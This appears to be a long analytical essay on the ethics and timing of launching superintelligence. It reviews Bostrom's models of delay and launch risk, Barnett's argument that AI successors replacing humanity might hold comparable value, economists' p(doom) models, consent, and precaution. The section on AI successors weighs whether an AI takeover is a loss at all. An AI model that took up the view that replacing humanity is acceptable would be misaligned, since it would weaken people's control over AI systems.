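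Bostrom counts the absence of a happy life as a loss, even though nobody exists to suffer it. People who hold the person-affecting view don't count the trillions of potential lives lost each second as a loss, and they give speed much more weight.

Someone can accept that future lives matter without simply adding them up. Bostrom notes that small gains in safety can still justify long delays if, say, part of what matters is diversity, which may grow more slowly than population. Diminishing returns actually strengthen the case for delay. If the billionth year of civilisation adds less value than the first, then losing a few years from a very long future removes less than a proportional share of its value, while extinction would still remove all of it.

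Discounting is a more serious problem. Bostrom says the argument can tolerate "some degree" of it, but for very long delays the discount rate has to be tiny. If each year counts for 1% less than the year before, an endless future is worth only about a hundred years at today's value, and one percentage point of safety is worth one year of delay. At a rate of 0.1%, the same gain is worth ten years. Most philosophers doubt that a life should matter less because it comes later. They accept discounting for the chance that the future never arrives, but that brings back Thorstad's problem of continuing risk.

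Toby Newberry points out in *How many lives does the future hold* that estimates like Bostrom's are for the number of people who could exist, not the expected number. Uncertainty about the number matters less than it seems when choosing between speed and safety, because the number cancels out of the comparison. Uncertainty about whether future lives will be good is harder to dismiss. If they were bad on balance, more of them would make things worse, and the case for safety would depend on whether waiting could improve them.

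### If AI successors also count

An asteroid that killed everyone would probably leave no civilisation behind, but a superintelligence that killed or replaced humanity might build its own, perhaps with conscious members whose lives went well. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the ethics of AI, argues that a consistent utilitarian should count those lives equally with human ones. He says the usual argument for delaying AI assumes that losing humanity means losing all future value, which relies on a preference for the human species that utilitarianism doesn't justify.

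Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) considers unaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't share human goals, from three moral perspectives. He finds that a long delay is clearly beneficial only if we value the survival of the human species for its own sake. He thinks the medical advances AI could bring are a strong reason to hurry if we prioritize people alive today. He accepts that someone could make a utilitarian case for delay, for example by showing that AIs are unlikely to be conscious, but thinks advocates of delay have rarely done so.

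This criticism largely doesn't apply to *Astronomical Waste*, because Bostrom defines existential risk in terms of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which can include AI. Barnett is objecting to the further step of treating any AI takeover as an existential catastrophe.

AI successors would also have to be very valuable to change the arithmetic much. If an AI civilisation were worth half as much as one that humans guided, preventing a takeover would save half the value of the future instead of all of it. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point would then justify five million years of safe waiting. If the AI civilisation were worth 99% as much, the same cut would still justify 100,000 years. Barnett therefore needs the stronger claim that an AI civilisation is as likely to be better than a human one as worse. He holds something close to this, arguing that most humans aren't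 utilitarians and that AIs trained on human writing will probably share many human moral concepts.

Commenters on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* mostly dispute this symmetry. One, who works on AI safety, expects nearly all the value of the future to come from deliberate attempts to create good lives, rather than from the by-products of economic activity. A civilisation's exact aims would then matter enormously. Even if two groups both wanted to create good experiences, one might get a hundred times as much good as the other from the same computing power. The commenter expects thoughtful humans to converge, after long reflection, on values similar to the commenter's own, and sees less reason to expect this of AIs.

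Barnett answers that happiness is just as valuable when a being pursues it selfishly, so ordinary consumption could account for much of the value. A large population of AIs might also produce more value than a small population of very rich humans. The commenter replies that selfish beings have little reason to create many others, so they would not use most of the universe's resources for this purpose.

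Another commenter offers a simple model with a million possible sets of values. Humans and AIs each hold a thousand of them, drawn at random, except that the humans' thousand is certain to include the commenter's own. Each side divides its resources equally among the sets it holds. Human control would then devote a thousandth of all resources to the commenter's values. AI control would have only a one in a thousand chance of including those values, so it would devote a millionth on average. The assumption that favours humans has some basis, since some humans are known to be utilitarians, while nobody yet knows what a superintelligence that had seized power would want.

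Barnett thinks that, given such ignorance, people should suspend judgement and decide by the more predictable effects on those now alive. But as the first commenter notes, humans who stay in control can later create AIs with the values they want. They probably could not reverse a takeover that turned out badly. That difference gives a utilitarian some reason to delay even without a firm opinion about which civilisation would be better, though this reason is weaker if human rule would also become entrenched. Barnett's objection should lower confidence that AI takeover means losing everything, but it does not apply to extinction from an engineered disease, which would leave no successor.

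### Giving the impersonal view part of the weight

*Astronomical Waste* shows that if the future is long, later dangers are low, and possible lives count, then the benefits lost by waiting are almost irrelevant to when a technology should be launched. Under those conditions, delay is right whenever it lowers the total danger from the wait and the launch. Many people find this view appealing but don't want it to settle everything. They also care specifically about people alive today, who may die before a delayed technology arrives.

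One way to combine the two views is to add up lives directly. The impersonal view then determines the answer even if it gets only 1% of the weight, because 1% of 10³⁸ lives is still far more than eight billion. Under this method, the view with the largest numbers always outweighs the others, which is a good reason to distrust the method.

A fairer method is to express the value of each launch date, on each view, as a share of what an immediate, certain success would be worth on that view, and then take a weighted average. Suppose, for illustration, that each year of delay loses 1% of the value of success on the person-affecting view and almost nothing on the impersonal view. With the other figures from the worked example, including a background hazard of 0.1% a year, the best launch dates are as follows.

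| Weight on the impersonal view | Launch when risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.5% | 16 years |
| 10% | 8.5% | 17 years |
| 50% | 4.9% | 22 years |
| 90% | 1.6% | 33 years |
| 100% | 0.9% | 38 years |

Giving the two views equal weight adds six years to the wait, compared with 22 under the impersonal view alone. It also roughly halves the launch risk that people should accept. The effect on the date is modest because safety work removes most of the danger early. Under either view, these figures support waiting more than a decade. The main disagreement is over whether to wait another twenty years to remove the last few percentage points of risk.

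## If only people now alive count: why the best delay becomes short

On the person-affecting view, delay is bad mainly because people die while waiting. Someone who dies a year before the arrival of a technology that would have cured them gets nothing from its later success. The background hazard in the earlier worked example excluded such deaths because it covered only disasters big enough to end humanity's future. Bostrom's 2026 models of superintelligence include them, and would also fit any other technology that might either kill everyone or greatly lengthen their lives.

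### Launching now or never

The simplest model offers a choice between launching at once and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person now alive has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, Bostrom supposes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises average life expectancy when

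(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

The limit depends on how much longer and better life would become. These are the highest launch risks at which launching still raises life expectancy, once each year counts in proportion to its quality:

| Average remaining life after a successful launch | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
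| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

At a launch risk of 97%, the average remaining lifespan would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, slightly better than 40. But that average combines a 97% chance that everyone would die at once with a 3% chance that people would live for many centuries.

So the model shows only that never launching gives a shorter average lifespan than launching now, unless the launch is almost certain to kill everyone. In the comments on the forum version, Bostrom warned that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" on this basis could be highly misleading. The model also doesn't show that launching now is better than launching later, because it doesn't include launching later as an option.

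### Adding time

Bostrom's next model lets people choose the date. As before, the launch risk after t years is P(t) = p₀e^(−rt), where p₀ is today's risk and r is the rate of safety progress. The model adds two hazard rates:

- m₀ is the hazard rate of death before launch. An average of 40 more years corresponds to 1/40, or 2.5% a year.
- m₁ is the hazard rate of death after a successful launch, 1/1,400, or about 0.07% a year.

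The average number of years that people now alive can still expect is then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P(t)) / m₁.

The first term is the time they live before the launch. The second is their chance of being alive at the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow.

To find the best date, compare what people gain and lose by waiting slightly longer. They gain a little more ordinary life, and they also gain safety, because launch risk falls at a rate of rP and each unit of risk removed is worth 1/m₁ years. Against this, they die at a rate of m₀ before the launch, and each death gives up a (1 − P) chance of 1/m₁ years. Multiplying everything by m₁, the gains and losses balance when

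m₁ + rP = m₀(1 − P).

Collecting the terms in P gives the launch risk at which people should stop waiting:

P* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

The time that the risk takes to fall from p₀ to P* is

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

In the earlier example, the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, so r = 0.105. The threshold is 0.0243 / 0.130, or 18.6%, and the risk falls to that level after 9.4 years.

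| Years waited | Share of people now alive who live to see the launch | Launch risk | Share who survive both the wait and the launch, on average | Expected remaining years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 700 |
| 5 | 88% | 29.5% | 62% | 875 |
| 9.4 | 79% | 18.6% | 64% | 910 |
| 20 | 61% | 6.1% | 57% | 813 |
| 38 | 39% | 0.9% | 38% | 561 |

With the same starting risk and progress, Binder's survival-only model gave a wait of 38 years and a launch risk of 0.9%. For people now alive, waiting that long is worse than launching today at a risk of 50%, because about three-fifths of them would die before the launch.

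Almost all of the difference comes from which deaths count as a loss from waiting. Binder's threshold was d / (d + r), where d is the background hazard. Raising d from 0.1% to 2.5% a year, to include ordinary deaths, lifts the threshold from 0.9% to 19.2% and cuts the wait from 38 years to 9.1. The remaining difference of about three months arises because Bostrom counts the ordinary years people live while they wait, and Binder does not. Binder had already remarked, in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger gambles than humanity as a whole.

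Extinction is still as bad for each living person as before. But a fatal heart attack during the delay is now just as bad for the person who has it, and heart attacks are much more common.

With the same rate of progress, anyone who puts today's risk below 18.6% should launch immediately. A starting risk of 20% justifies a wait of eight months, and even a starting risk of 99% justifies only 16 years. Slower progress raises the threshold. If safety work removes just 1% of the remaining risk each year, people should launch as soon as the risk is below 69%. (For a starting risk of 95% at this rate, the paper's table gives a wait of 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4.)

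Assuming a constant death rate probably makes these waits too short. Bostrom uses 2.5% a year because it gives people an average of 40 more years to live. But only about 0.8% of people die each year, or 62 million out of some eight billion, and most people now alive will die decades from now. Whether it is worth waiting longer depends on the death rate at the time of the decision. At 0.8%, people in the worked example would wait 19.5 years instead of the model's 9.4, and launch at a risk of 6.4%. The right answer is somewhere between the two, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. That is still much shorter than 38 years.

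### Discounting, better lives and diminishing returns

Bostrom then changes how people value their future years, starting with discounting. A discount rate of 3% a year lengthens the wait in the worked example from 9.4 years to 11.3, because the centuries after a successful launch lose most of their value while the next few decades, which a failed launch would destroy, keep much of theirs. The effect is larger when safety improves slowly. If safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, someone who does not discount should launch at once despite a 50% risk, but someone who discounts at 3% should wait 29 years.

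The better life would be after the launch, the shorter the best wait. With the 3% discount rate, the wait falls to 6.7 years if life becomes twice as good and to 4.1 years if it becomes ten times as good. Even if life after the launch were infinitely better, the best wait would still be 3.6 years. In that case, people's present lives would hardly matter in comparison, so they would aim only to maximise their chance of reaching the new life. A short wait improves that chance because the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year.

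Discounting can make the best delay shorter or longer. A higher discount rate gives the coming year more weight relative to all later ones, so it matters more which choice offers the better coming year. Waiting gives people a year of ordinary life, while launching gives them a year of better life if it succeeds and no year at all if it fails. Suppose life after a successful launch is twice as good. If the chance of success is above one half, launching offers the better year on average, so impatient people should launch sooner. If the chance is below one half, they should launch later.

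Bostrom's tables show that a higher discount rate can shorten or lengthen the best delay. With safety progress of 10% a year and a starting risk of 50%, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% cuts the best delay from 7.7 years to 5.7. With progress of 1% a year and a starting risk of 80%, the same change lengthens it from 21.9 years to 31.4. If the launch would make life longer but no better, the coming year is always better without it, so discounting always lengthens the delay.

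The last change makes each extra year of life worth less than the one before. As Bostrom notes, few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. He uses estimates from health economics in which the value of a lifespan rises with its length to the power of about 0.74. By itself, this makes 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times. With life twice as good and a 3% discount rate, the best delay rises from 6.7 years to 8.4, or to 9.0 if the power is 0.65.

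The effect is modest, but the evidence for it comes from ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows how people who had already lived 500 years would value another 500. Someone who thinks a century or so is enough should wait considerably longer than these figures suggest.

| What counts, with a 50% starting risk and 10% progress a year | Launch when risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Only humanity's survival | 0.9% | 38 years |
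| Years of life for people now alive | 18.6% | 9.4 years |
| The same, discounted at 3% a year | 15.1% | 11.3 years |
| Discounted, with life twice as good after launch | 24.7% | 6.7 years |
| Discounted, twice as good, with diminishing returns | 20.6% | 8.4 years |
| Discounted, with life ten times as good after launch | 32.4% | 4.1 years |

Every version that counts the lives of people now alive puts the best delay at four to twelve years. These versions all assume steady safety progress, unlike Bostrom's later multiphase model. They also average over a population in which the old and the sick have much more to gain from a shorter delay than the young.

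### When the benefit is wealth

Economists have mostly studied a different benefit, faster growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones considers a planner deciding how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the best length of time depends heavily on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

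A simplified example with illustrative figures shows why. Suppose that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Suppose also that people now value a year of life at six times a year's consumption, judging by what they would pay for small improvements in safety. Another year of AI adds 10% to consumption, and its risk of extinction is as bad as losing 6% of consumption (1% × 6), so the extra year is worth having. But as people grow richer, they value extra consumption less relative to staying alive. The planner should switch the AI off when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

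How soon that happens depends on what economists call relative risk aversion. If it is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so welfare approaches a ceiling as people get richer.

| Relative risk aversion | How long to run the AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 4.4% |
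| 3 | 2.4 years | 2.4% |

Jones also finds, in Bostrom's summary, that the planner should tolerate much more risk if AI lowers death rates. Longer life differs from wealth in that a rich person may have little use for a second house but still want another decade of life.

Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach stricter conclusions in *The Economics of p(doom)*, whose title uses a common shorthand for the probability that AI destroys humanity. They ask what risk of immediate extinction a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth. In their model, consumption grows by 1.75% a year for ever without AI that can replace all human labour, and growth might reach 30% with it. At a discount rate of 3%, the planner would accept a risk of up to 45% if risk aversion is 1, but only 0.28% if it is 1.5, which they consider realistic, and about 0.001% if it is 2. They also note that the heads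 of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have estimated the actual risk at about 10 to 25%.

With risk aversion of 1, the planner would accept up to about eight years without the faster growth to remove a 10% launch risk. With risk aversion of 1.5, the planner would rather give up the technology altogether than run that risk.

The very small figures depend on an assumption about how well off people already are. A back-calculation from the published results suggests that today's consumption is set at about 47,000 times the level at which life would have no value. With risk aversion of 1.5, people would then already enjoy 99.5% of the greatest welfare that any amount of wealth could bring, so they should not risk their lives for the rest. If today's consumption were only 50 times that level, the tolerable risk would be about 9% with risk aversion of 1.5 and about 1% with risk aversion of 2. The planner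 still becomes much more cautious as risk aversion rises, but the claim that almost no risk is tolerable depends on the much higher consumption ratio.

Growiec and Prettner count humanity's consumption for ever, at a discount, rather than only that of people now alive. They also leave longer lives out of their main calculations, and they accept that lower death rates would favour taking the gamble. Their results are therefore compatible with Bostrom's. If a technology would mainly make comfortable people richer, even a small chance of extinction may be too much to accept. On the person-affecting view, a large chance can be worth taking only if the technology would save or greatly extend their lives.

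### Is 1,400 years a reasonable figure?

Bostrom's assumption of a 1,400-year lifespan has little effect on the wait in the worked example. Even if people could live for ever after a successful launch, the wait would fall only from 9.4 years to 9.1. A longer life to come makes it more important to reach the launch alive, but also more important to survive it. Several readers of the forum version called the 1,400-year figure arbitrary, and one wrongly suggested that a figure of a million years would have led the model to recommend an immediate launch in nearly every case.

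Shorter lifespans make more difference. If a successful launch gave people an average of 100 more years, the best wait would be 14 years, and if it gave them 60, it would be 19.5. Another reader doubted that everyone would get the new treatments. If only one survivor in ten had 1,400 years left and the rest had their usual 40, the average would still be 176 years and the best wait would be 11.5. The answer is therefore fairly robust, provided that a launch would greatly increase the average lifespan, which most technologies would not do. A gene drive that eliminated malaria, for example, would save many lives but would not add decades to the average lifespan.

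### If medicine improves anyway

The best delay depends much more on the death rate before launch than on the lifespan after it. If ordinary medical progress halved that rate, people in the worked example should wait 15 years and launch at a risk of 10%. If it cut the rate by 90%, they should wait 32 years and launch at a risk of 1.7%, which is close to what would be best if only humanity's survival counted.

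Bostrom accepts this and gives the example of people who become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. They might then sensibly postpone the launch for 50 years, because that wait would be no more deadly than a wait of less than ten years is now. The treatment for age-related decline would not have to exist yet, since a reliable prospect of it would lengthen people's expected lives.

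One critic in the comments objected that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. His main tables in effect set the probability at zero. Bostrom replied, without giving numbers, that progress against ageing has been slow. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he sees as a reason for any pause to come as late as possible. Other readers mentioned cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that existing methods preserve people well enough, but very few people choose them.

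The criticism is a good one. Even a moderate chance of a medical breakthrough in the next 20 years would lengthen the best delay, and research on ageing would make waiting less deadly even if no one launched a superintelligence. The criticism is weaker for people who are already old or ill, since the breakthrough would probably come too late for them.

### If people want humanity to continue

The models count how long and how well people live. Häggström objects that most people care about much more. He doubts that many would answer 95%, 20% or even 1% if asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000. He expects them to find the question absurd. Similarly, a commenter on the forum version said that ordinary people want their children to be happy, want the world not to end and want to live in a world they understand.

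Bostrom answered that the person-affecting view may be one part of a more plausible view, though he does not think it is correct all things considered, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. He argued that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. He agreed that a wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis, which he had set aside.

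He also argued that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. The critics did not dispute this, but replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there will be any. They seem to be right. A government that spends little on the distant future would still be horrified by a plan with an 18.6% chance of permanently ending its country.

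Even a fairly weak wish for humanity to continue greatly lengthens the best delay. Suppose people now alive would give up a tenth of their expected lifespan for the sake of later generations. In the worked example, they could then wait 19.6 years instead of 9.4, and the launch risk would fall from 18.6% to 6.3%. This sacrifice allows such a long wait because moderate changes in the launch date have little effect on their own prospects. Doubling the delay is therefore only modestly worse for people who care only about those now living, and much better for anyone who also wants humanity to continue.

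### A deal that kills 97% of people

Another objection concerns a footnote in which Bostrom lets the launch risk stand for the expected share of people who die. A commenter on the forum version imagined a deal certain to kill 97% of humanity and give the other 3% a lifespan of 1,400 years. In the go/no-go model, this deal is exactly as good as a launch with a 97% risk of killing everyone, because both give an average of 42 years. That is more than the 40 years expected without a launch, so the deal counts as better than not launching, though almost everyone would find it monstrous.

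The commenter then argued that the gamble is worse than the deal, because the deal would leave about 240 million survivors who could have descendants, while the gamble would leave nobody in 97 cases out of 100. So anyone who rejects the deal and cares even slightly about future generations should reject the gamble too.

Bostrom repeated in reply that the simple model calculates only the effect on life expectancy, and that his later models include some of what it leaves out. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, even when the results are equally good or bad. He added that the deal treats people very unequally. A fair lottery would give everyone the same chance beforehand, but some egalitarians also care whether the outcomes are equal.

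The first reply addresses the 97% figure but not the argument. As the commenter noted, the same comparison applies to whatever risk remains on the best launch date. In the worked example that risk is 18.6%, and the equivalent deal would kill about 1.5 billion people. The second reply is less convincing for the people who carry out the launch, because they do more than allow something to happen. The third gives a real reason to prefer the gamble, but that reason has to outweigh the loss of all later generations.

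But the deal may seem monstrous partly because the people it puts at risk haven't agreed to it. Surgeons who perform 10,000 bypass operations at a 2% risk of death can be nearly certain that about 200 of their patients will die so that the others can live longer. Nobody calls this monstrous, because each patient agreed to the operation.

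## Who may impose the remaining risk on everyone else

Unlike a bypass operation, a launch would expose everyone to its risk, including people who had refused. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a canal bridge as it starts to rise and asks the three passengers whether to jump the gap. Any sane passenger would refuse to take a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car to save five minutes.

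The jump is a bad gamble anyway, so the example doesn't show that consent matters in its own right. Suppose instead that one passenger is having a heart attack and has a 20% chance of dying unless the taxi jumps. With four people in the car, jumping leads to 0.04 expected deaths and waiting to 0.2, so the odds now favour the jump. But the two healthy passengers would be risking their lives for someone else, and the driver should still ask them. Expected value adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them, so the total can be favourable even when some people can only lose and never agreed to the risk.

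### Asking eight billion people

A single patient can veto some treatments against the will of many experts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains. Under the same rule, any one of eight billion people could stop a launch. Häggström concludes that the medical idea of consent fits badly when a project affects a whole society. He cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks nothing less than a right to opt out should be called informed consent.

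Häggström asks for democratic consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, he asks for the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population". His proposal rests on the idea, which seems right, that a decision of this size belongs to the public rather than to a few companies. It can't rest on each person's right to refuse, which is what makes the taxi example persuasive, because an outvoted minority would still run the risk. But no existing institution could hold such a vote.

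People would also have to agree to a particular level of risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance that AI development ends in human extinction, which he calls his "Faust parameter". Häggström does not give a number for himself, but says it is far below the present danger, which he puts in double digits. He also warns against applying such a number to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them.

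A different test does not require asking everyone. Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, but allows others to override it if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Road traffic roughly passes this test because, although drivers endanger pedestrians, nearly everyone gains from transport and lives under the same rules. An exception like this is necessary because people raise others' risk of death whenever they drive to work or talk to someone while carrying flu, as Decker points out in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

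A launch could meet the benefit requirement in Hansson's test, since in Bostrom's models the average person can gain life expectancy even if the launch is fairly risky. It is less likely to meet the fairness requirement, because everyone would share the danger but the technology's owners might keep much of the gain. Even an equal share would be worth more to some people than to others.

### Does delay impose deaths too?

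Delay also has victims who never agreed to it. If a successful launch would have saved most of the people who die during the delay, it seems one-sided to require consent for launching but not for waiting. The usual reply is that killing people through a failed launch is worse than letting them die by waiting.

Philosophers disagree about whether this difference matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes two cases from James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Most people think Jones is as bad as Smith, and Rachels concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

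A case from Frances Kamm supports the opposite view. A runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and a bystander could turn it onto a track where there are five others. Turning the trolley would clearly be wrong, but it would be permissible if killing were no worse than letting die. By the same reasoning, it would be wrong to launch a technology that was expected to kill as many people as it saved.

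Kamm argues that people who are left to die lose only the life that someone's help would have given them. This applies well to a launch. A 75-year-old who dies of heart disease during a delay loses years that only the technology could have provided, while a 30-year-old killed by a failed launch loses perhaps fifty years that they would have had without the technology.

It also matters who is responsible for the delay. For Philippa Foot, people do harm when they start a harmful process or keep it going, and allow harm when they fail to stop the process or when they remove something that would have stopped it. A company that holds back its own technology therefore allows deaths from the diseases it could have cured. The case of a government that forbids the company to launch is less clear. Fiona Woollard argues that removing a barrier to harm can count as doing harm if the barrier belonged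 to the victim. On that account, a government that seized a finished cure from patients who had already bought it would be harming them. A ban on a technology that nobody yet has is much closer to allowing harm. The distinction therefore probably supports a delay imposed early more than one imposed when the technology is ready and known to work.

None of this makes the difference absolute. Warren Quinn holds that it takes stronger reasons to justify doing harm than to justify allowing it, but that strong enough reasons can do so. Suppose that a death caused by the launch counts k times as much as a death during the wait. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, the launch risk at which people should stop waiting is then divided by k:

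P* = (m₀ − m₁) / (k(m₀ + r)).

In the worked example, the effect is as follows.

| Weight on deaths the launch causes | Launch when risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.6% | 9.4 years |
| 2 | 9.3% | 16 years |
| 10 | 1.9% | 31 years |

The difference between killing and letting die can more than triple the delay, but it rules out launching only if it is absolute, and an absolute rule against risking other people's lives would also forbid driving. Unlike the choice in the trolley case, a launch would mostly endanger the same people it might save. In this respect it is more like operating on an unconscious patient, which doctors may do without consent if the operation is in the patient's interest. But doctors do this because they cannot ask the patient, whereas most people could be asked about a launch.

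### The old and the young

People also disagree about timing because they have different amounts to gain and lose. Bostrom says that old, sick, poor or miserable people should, other things being equal, prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. The old and sick may not survive a long wait, and people with hard lives lose less if the launch fails.

He gives no figures by age, but we can calculate them from his model by letting each person's death rate rise as they age. The next table assumes a death rate of 5% a year at age 80, halving with every eight years below that, which is roughly right for adults in rich countries. The last two columns give the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch.

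| Age now | Best wait | Launch risk then | Survival if launch is in 3 years | Survival if launch is in 29 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 29 years | 2.4% | 63% | 94% |
| 40 | 19 years | 6.6% | 63% | 80% |
| 60 | 10 years | 17% | 62% | 31% |
| 80 | 3 years | 37% | 54% | 0.1% |

The interests of the young and the old conflict severely. If the technology is launched on the date that is best for today's 20-year-olds, almost all of today's 80-year-olds will have died before then. Launching on the best date for the 80-year-olds makes a 20-year-old's chance of survival about 30 percentage points lower than it could have been. A late launch puts most of the danger on the old, while an early one spreads it fairly evenly across ages.

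A majority vote protects the public from a reckless company, but it does little to protect a minority who cannot wait. If everyone voted in their own interest, a person of the world's median age, a little over 30, would choose to wait about 23 years at these death rates. Only about 2% of today's 80-year-olds would live to see the launch.

On average, people in poor countries should prefer an earlier launch than people in rich ones, provided that the benefits reach them. They are younger on average, which favors a longer delay, but Bostrom points out that they also die younger. Life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in the average person's remaining years is much smaller, but people in the poorest countries still have fewer left. If new treatments took twenty years to reach them, much of this reason to hurry would disappear.

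### Priority to the worse off

Many people think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that this view, *prioritarianism*, shortens the best delay, because the worst-off people tend to gain the most from an early launch. The effect may be fairly small. With the figures above, in a society split equally between 20-year-olds and 80-year-olds, launching in about six and a half years saves the most lives. If each older person's survival counts twice as much, the best date is about five years away.

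The argument depends on how one decides who is worse off. Giving priority to people with the fewest years left favours the old and shortens the delay, while giving it to those who have lived the fewest years so far favours the young and lengthens it. Bostrom rejects counting only the years lived so far. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they receive the only dose of a drug, which would let either live to 50. The younger one doesn't seem to have a stronger claim. Bostrom thinks it more plausible to compare total lifespans. In rich countries this still favours the old somewhat, because today's children will probably live longer thanks to decades of medical progress.

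A view he calls the "full cup" has a larger effect. It holds that dying before about seventy is bad, but living much longer is not significantly better. A 30-year-old who would reach seventy anyway would therefore gain only better years from a launch, not extra ones. If life would be no better afterwards, this person should accept no launch risk. If it would be twice as good, they should wait about 13 years in the worked example and launch at a risk of 13%. People over seventy have little to gain or lose either way, so the length of the delay depends almost entirely on the interests of the young.

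Bostrom thinks the "full cup" idea seems plausible mainly because old age now brings pain, illness and loneliness, which a successful launch might remove. He notes that old people value their lives highly even under present conditions. When one study asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a year of life they would trade for excellent health, over two-thirds offered a month or less.

This is good evidence that life after seventy is worth living, but it doesn't settle what people may demand of each other. Someone could agree that the eighty-first year is as good as the thirty-first and still think everyone should have a chance at seventy years before anyone gambles those years for a chance at a thousand. Bostrom mentions the related "fair innings" view in medical ethics, but sets it aside because it concerns fairness between people rather than the value of a year. Fairness is more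 relevant to who may impose a risk on whom, and it supports a longer delay than his calculations do.

### Precaution on both sides

When people cannot agree on the odds or on whose interests should come first, they often appeal to the precautionary principle. Under its weak form, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for failing to guard against serious harm. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, contains a version limited to cost-effective measures. Few people reject this form, but it only rules out one excuse for inaction and doesn't establish how much caution is enough.

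The strong form of the precautionary principle says that an activity that might cause serious harm must not go ahead until its proponents have shown it to be safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that, taken seriously, this forbids every option, because precautions carry risks too. Giving up nuclear power to avoid accidents may mean burning more coal, which also kills people. Sunstein argues that the principle seems to give guidance only because people look at some of the dangers and ignore the others. The strong form would forbid both launching a dangerous technology and delaying it, since nobody can prove that either is safe. A launch might kill everyone, and a delay might leave humanity exposed to an engineered pandemic that the technology could have stopped.

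The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tries to repair the principle in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) by limiting when it applies. He would have people choose the option with the least bad worst case, but only under four conditions:

- They have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could turn out unacceptably badly.
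- The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

A launch of superintelligence arguably meets Gardiner's first, third and fourth conditions. The second is harder to meet, because it requires people to care little about what they might gain by not waiting. Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive loses little by waiting ten years, but a patient with a year to live cares a great deal about what the launch might bring. Waiting must also guarantee a tolerable outcome, and it doesn't guarantee one for that patient. Gardiner's version therefore supports delay mostly for people who already had reason to favour it.

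Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), instead requires consistency, meaning that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also forbid it. If the principle applies to anything that might lead to millions of deaths, it forbids both the launch and the delay, so it can't justify either. If it applies only to credible threats of human extinction, it forbids a risky launch but still allows a ten-year delay, unless the delay itself creates such a threat. An engineered pandemic might be one, especially if the delay were longer.

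Steel also wants precautions to be proportionate, with stronger measures against threats that are more plausible and more severe. This probably rescues the principle, and it favours delay when a launch is very dangerous and a few years of waiting are fairly safe. But once people compare the plausibility and severity of the threats from launching and from waiting, they are close to the earlier rule of waiting only as long as another year removes more danger than it adds. Precaution mainly adds a way to act before anyone can put reliable numbers into that rule.

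### What people say they want

Surveys are a poor substitute for a vote, but they give some idea of how people might vote. In September 2026 AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both parties said it was developing too fast (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans).

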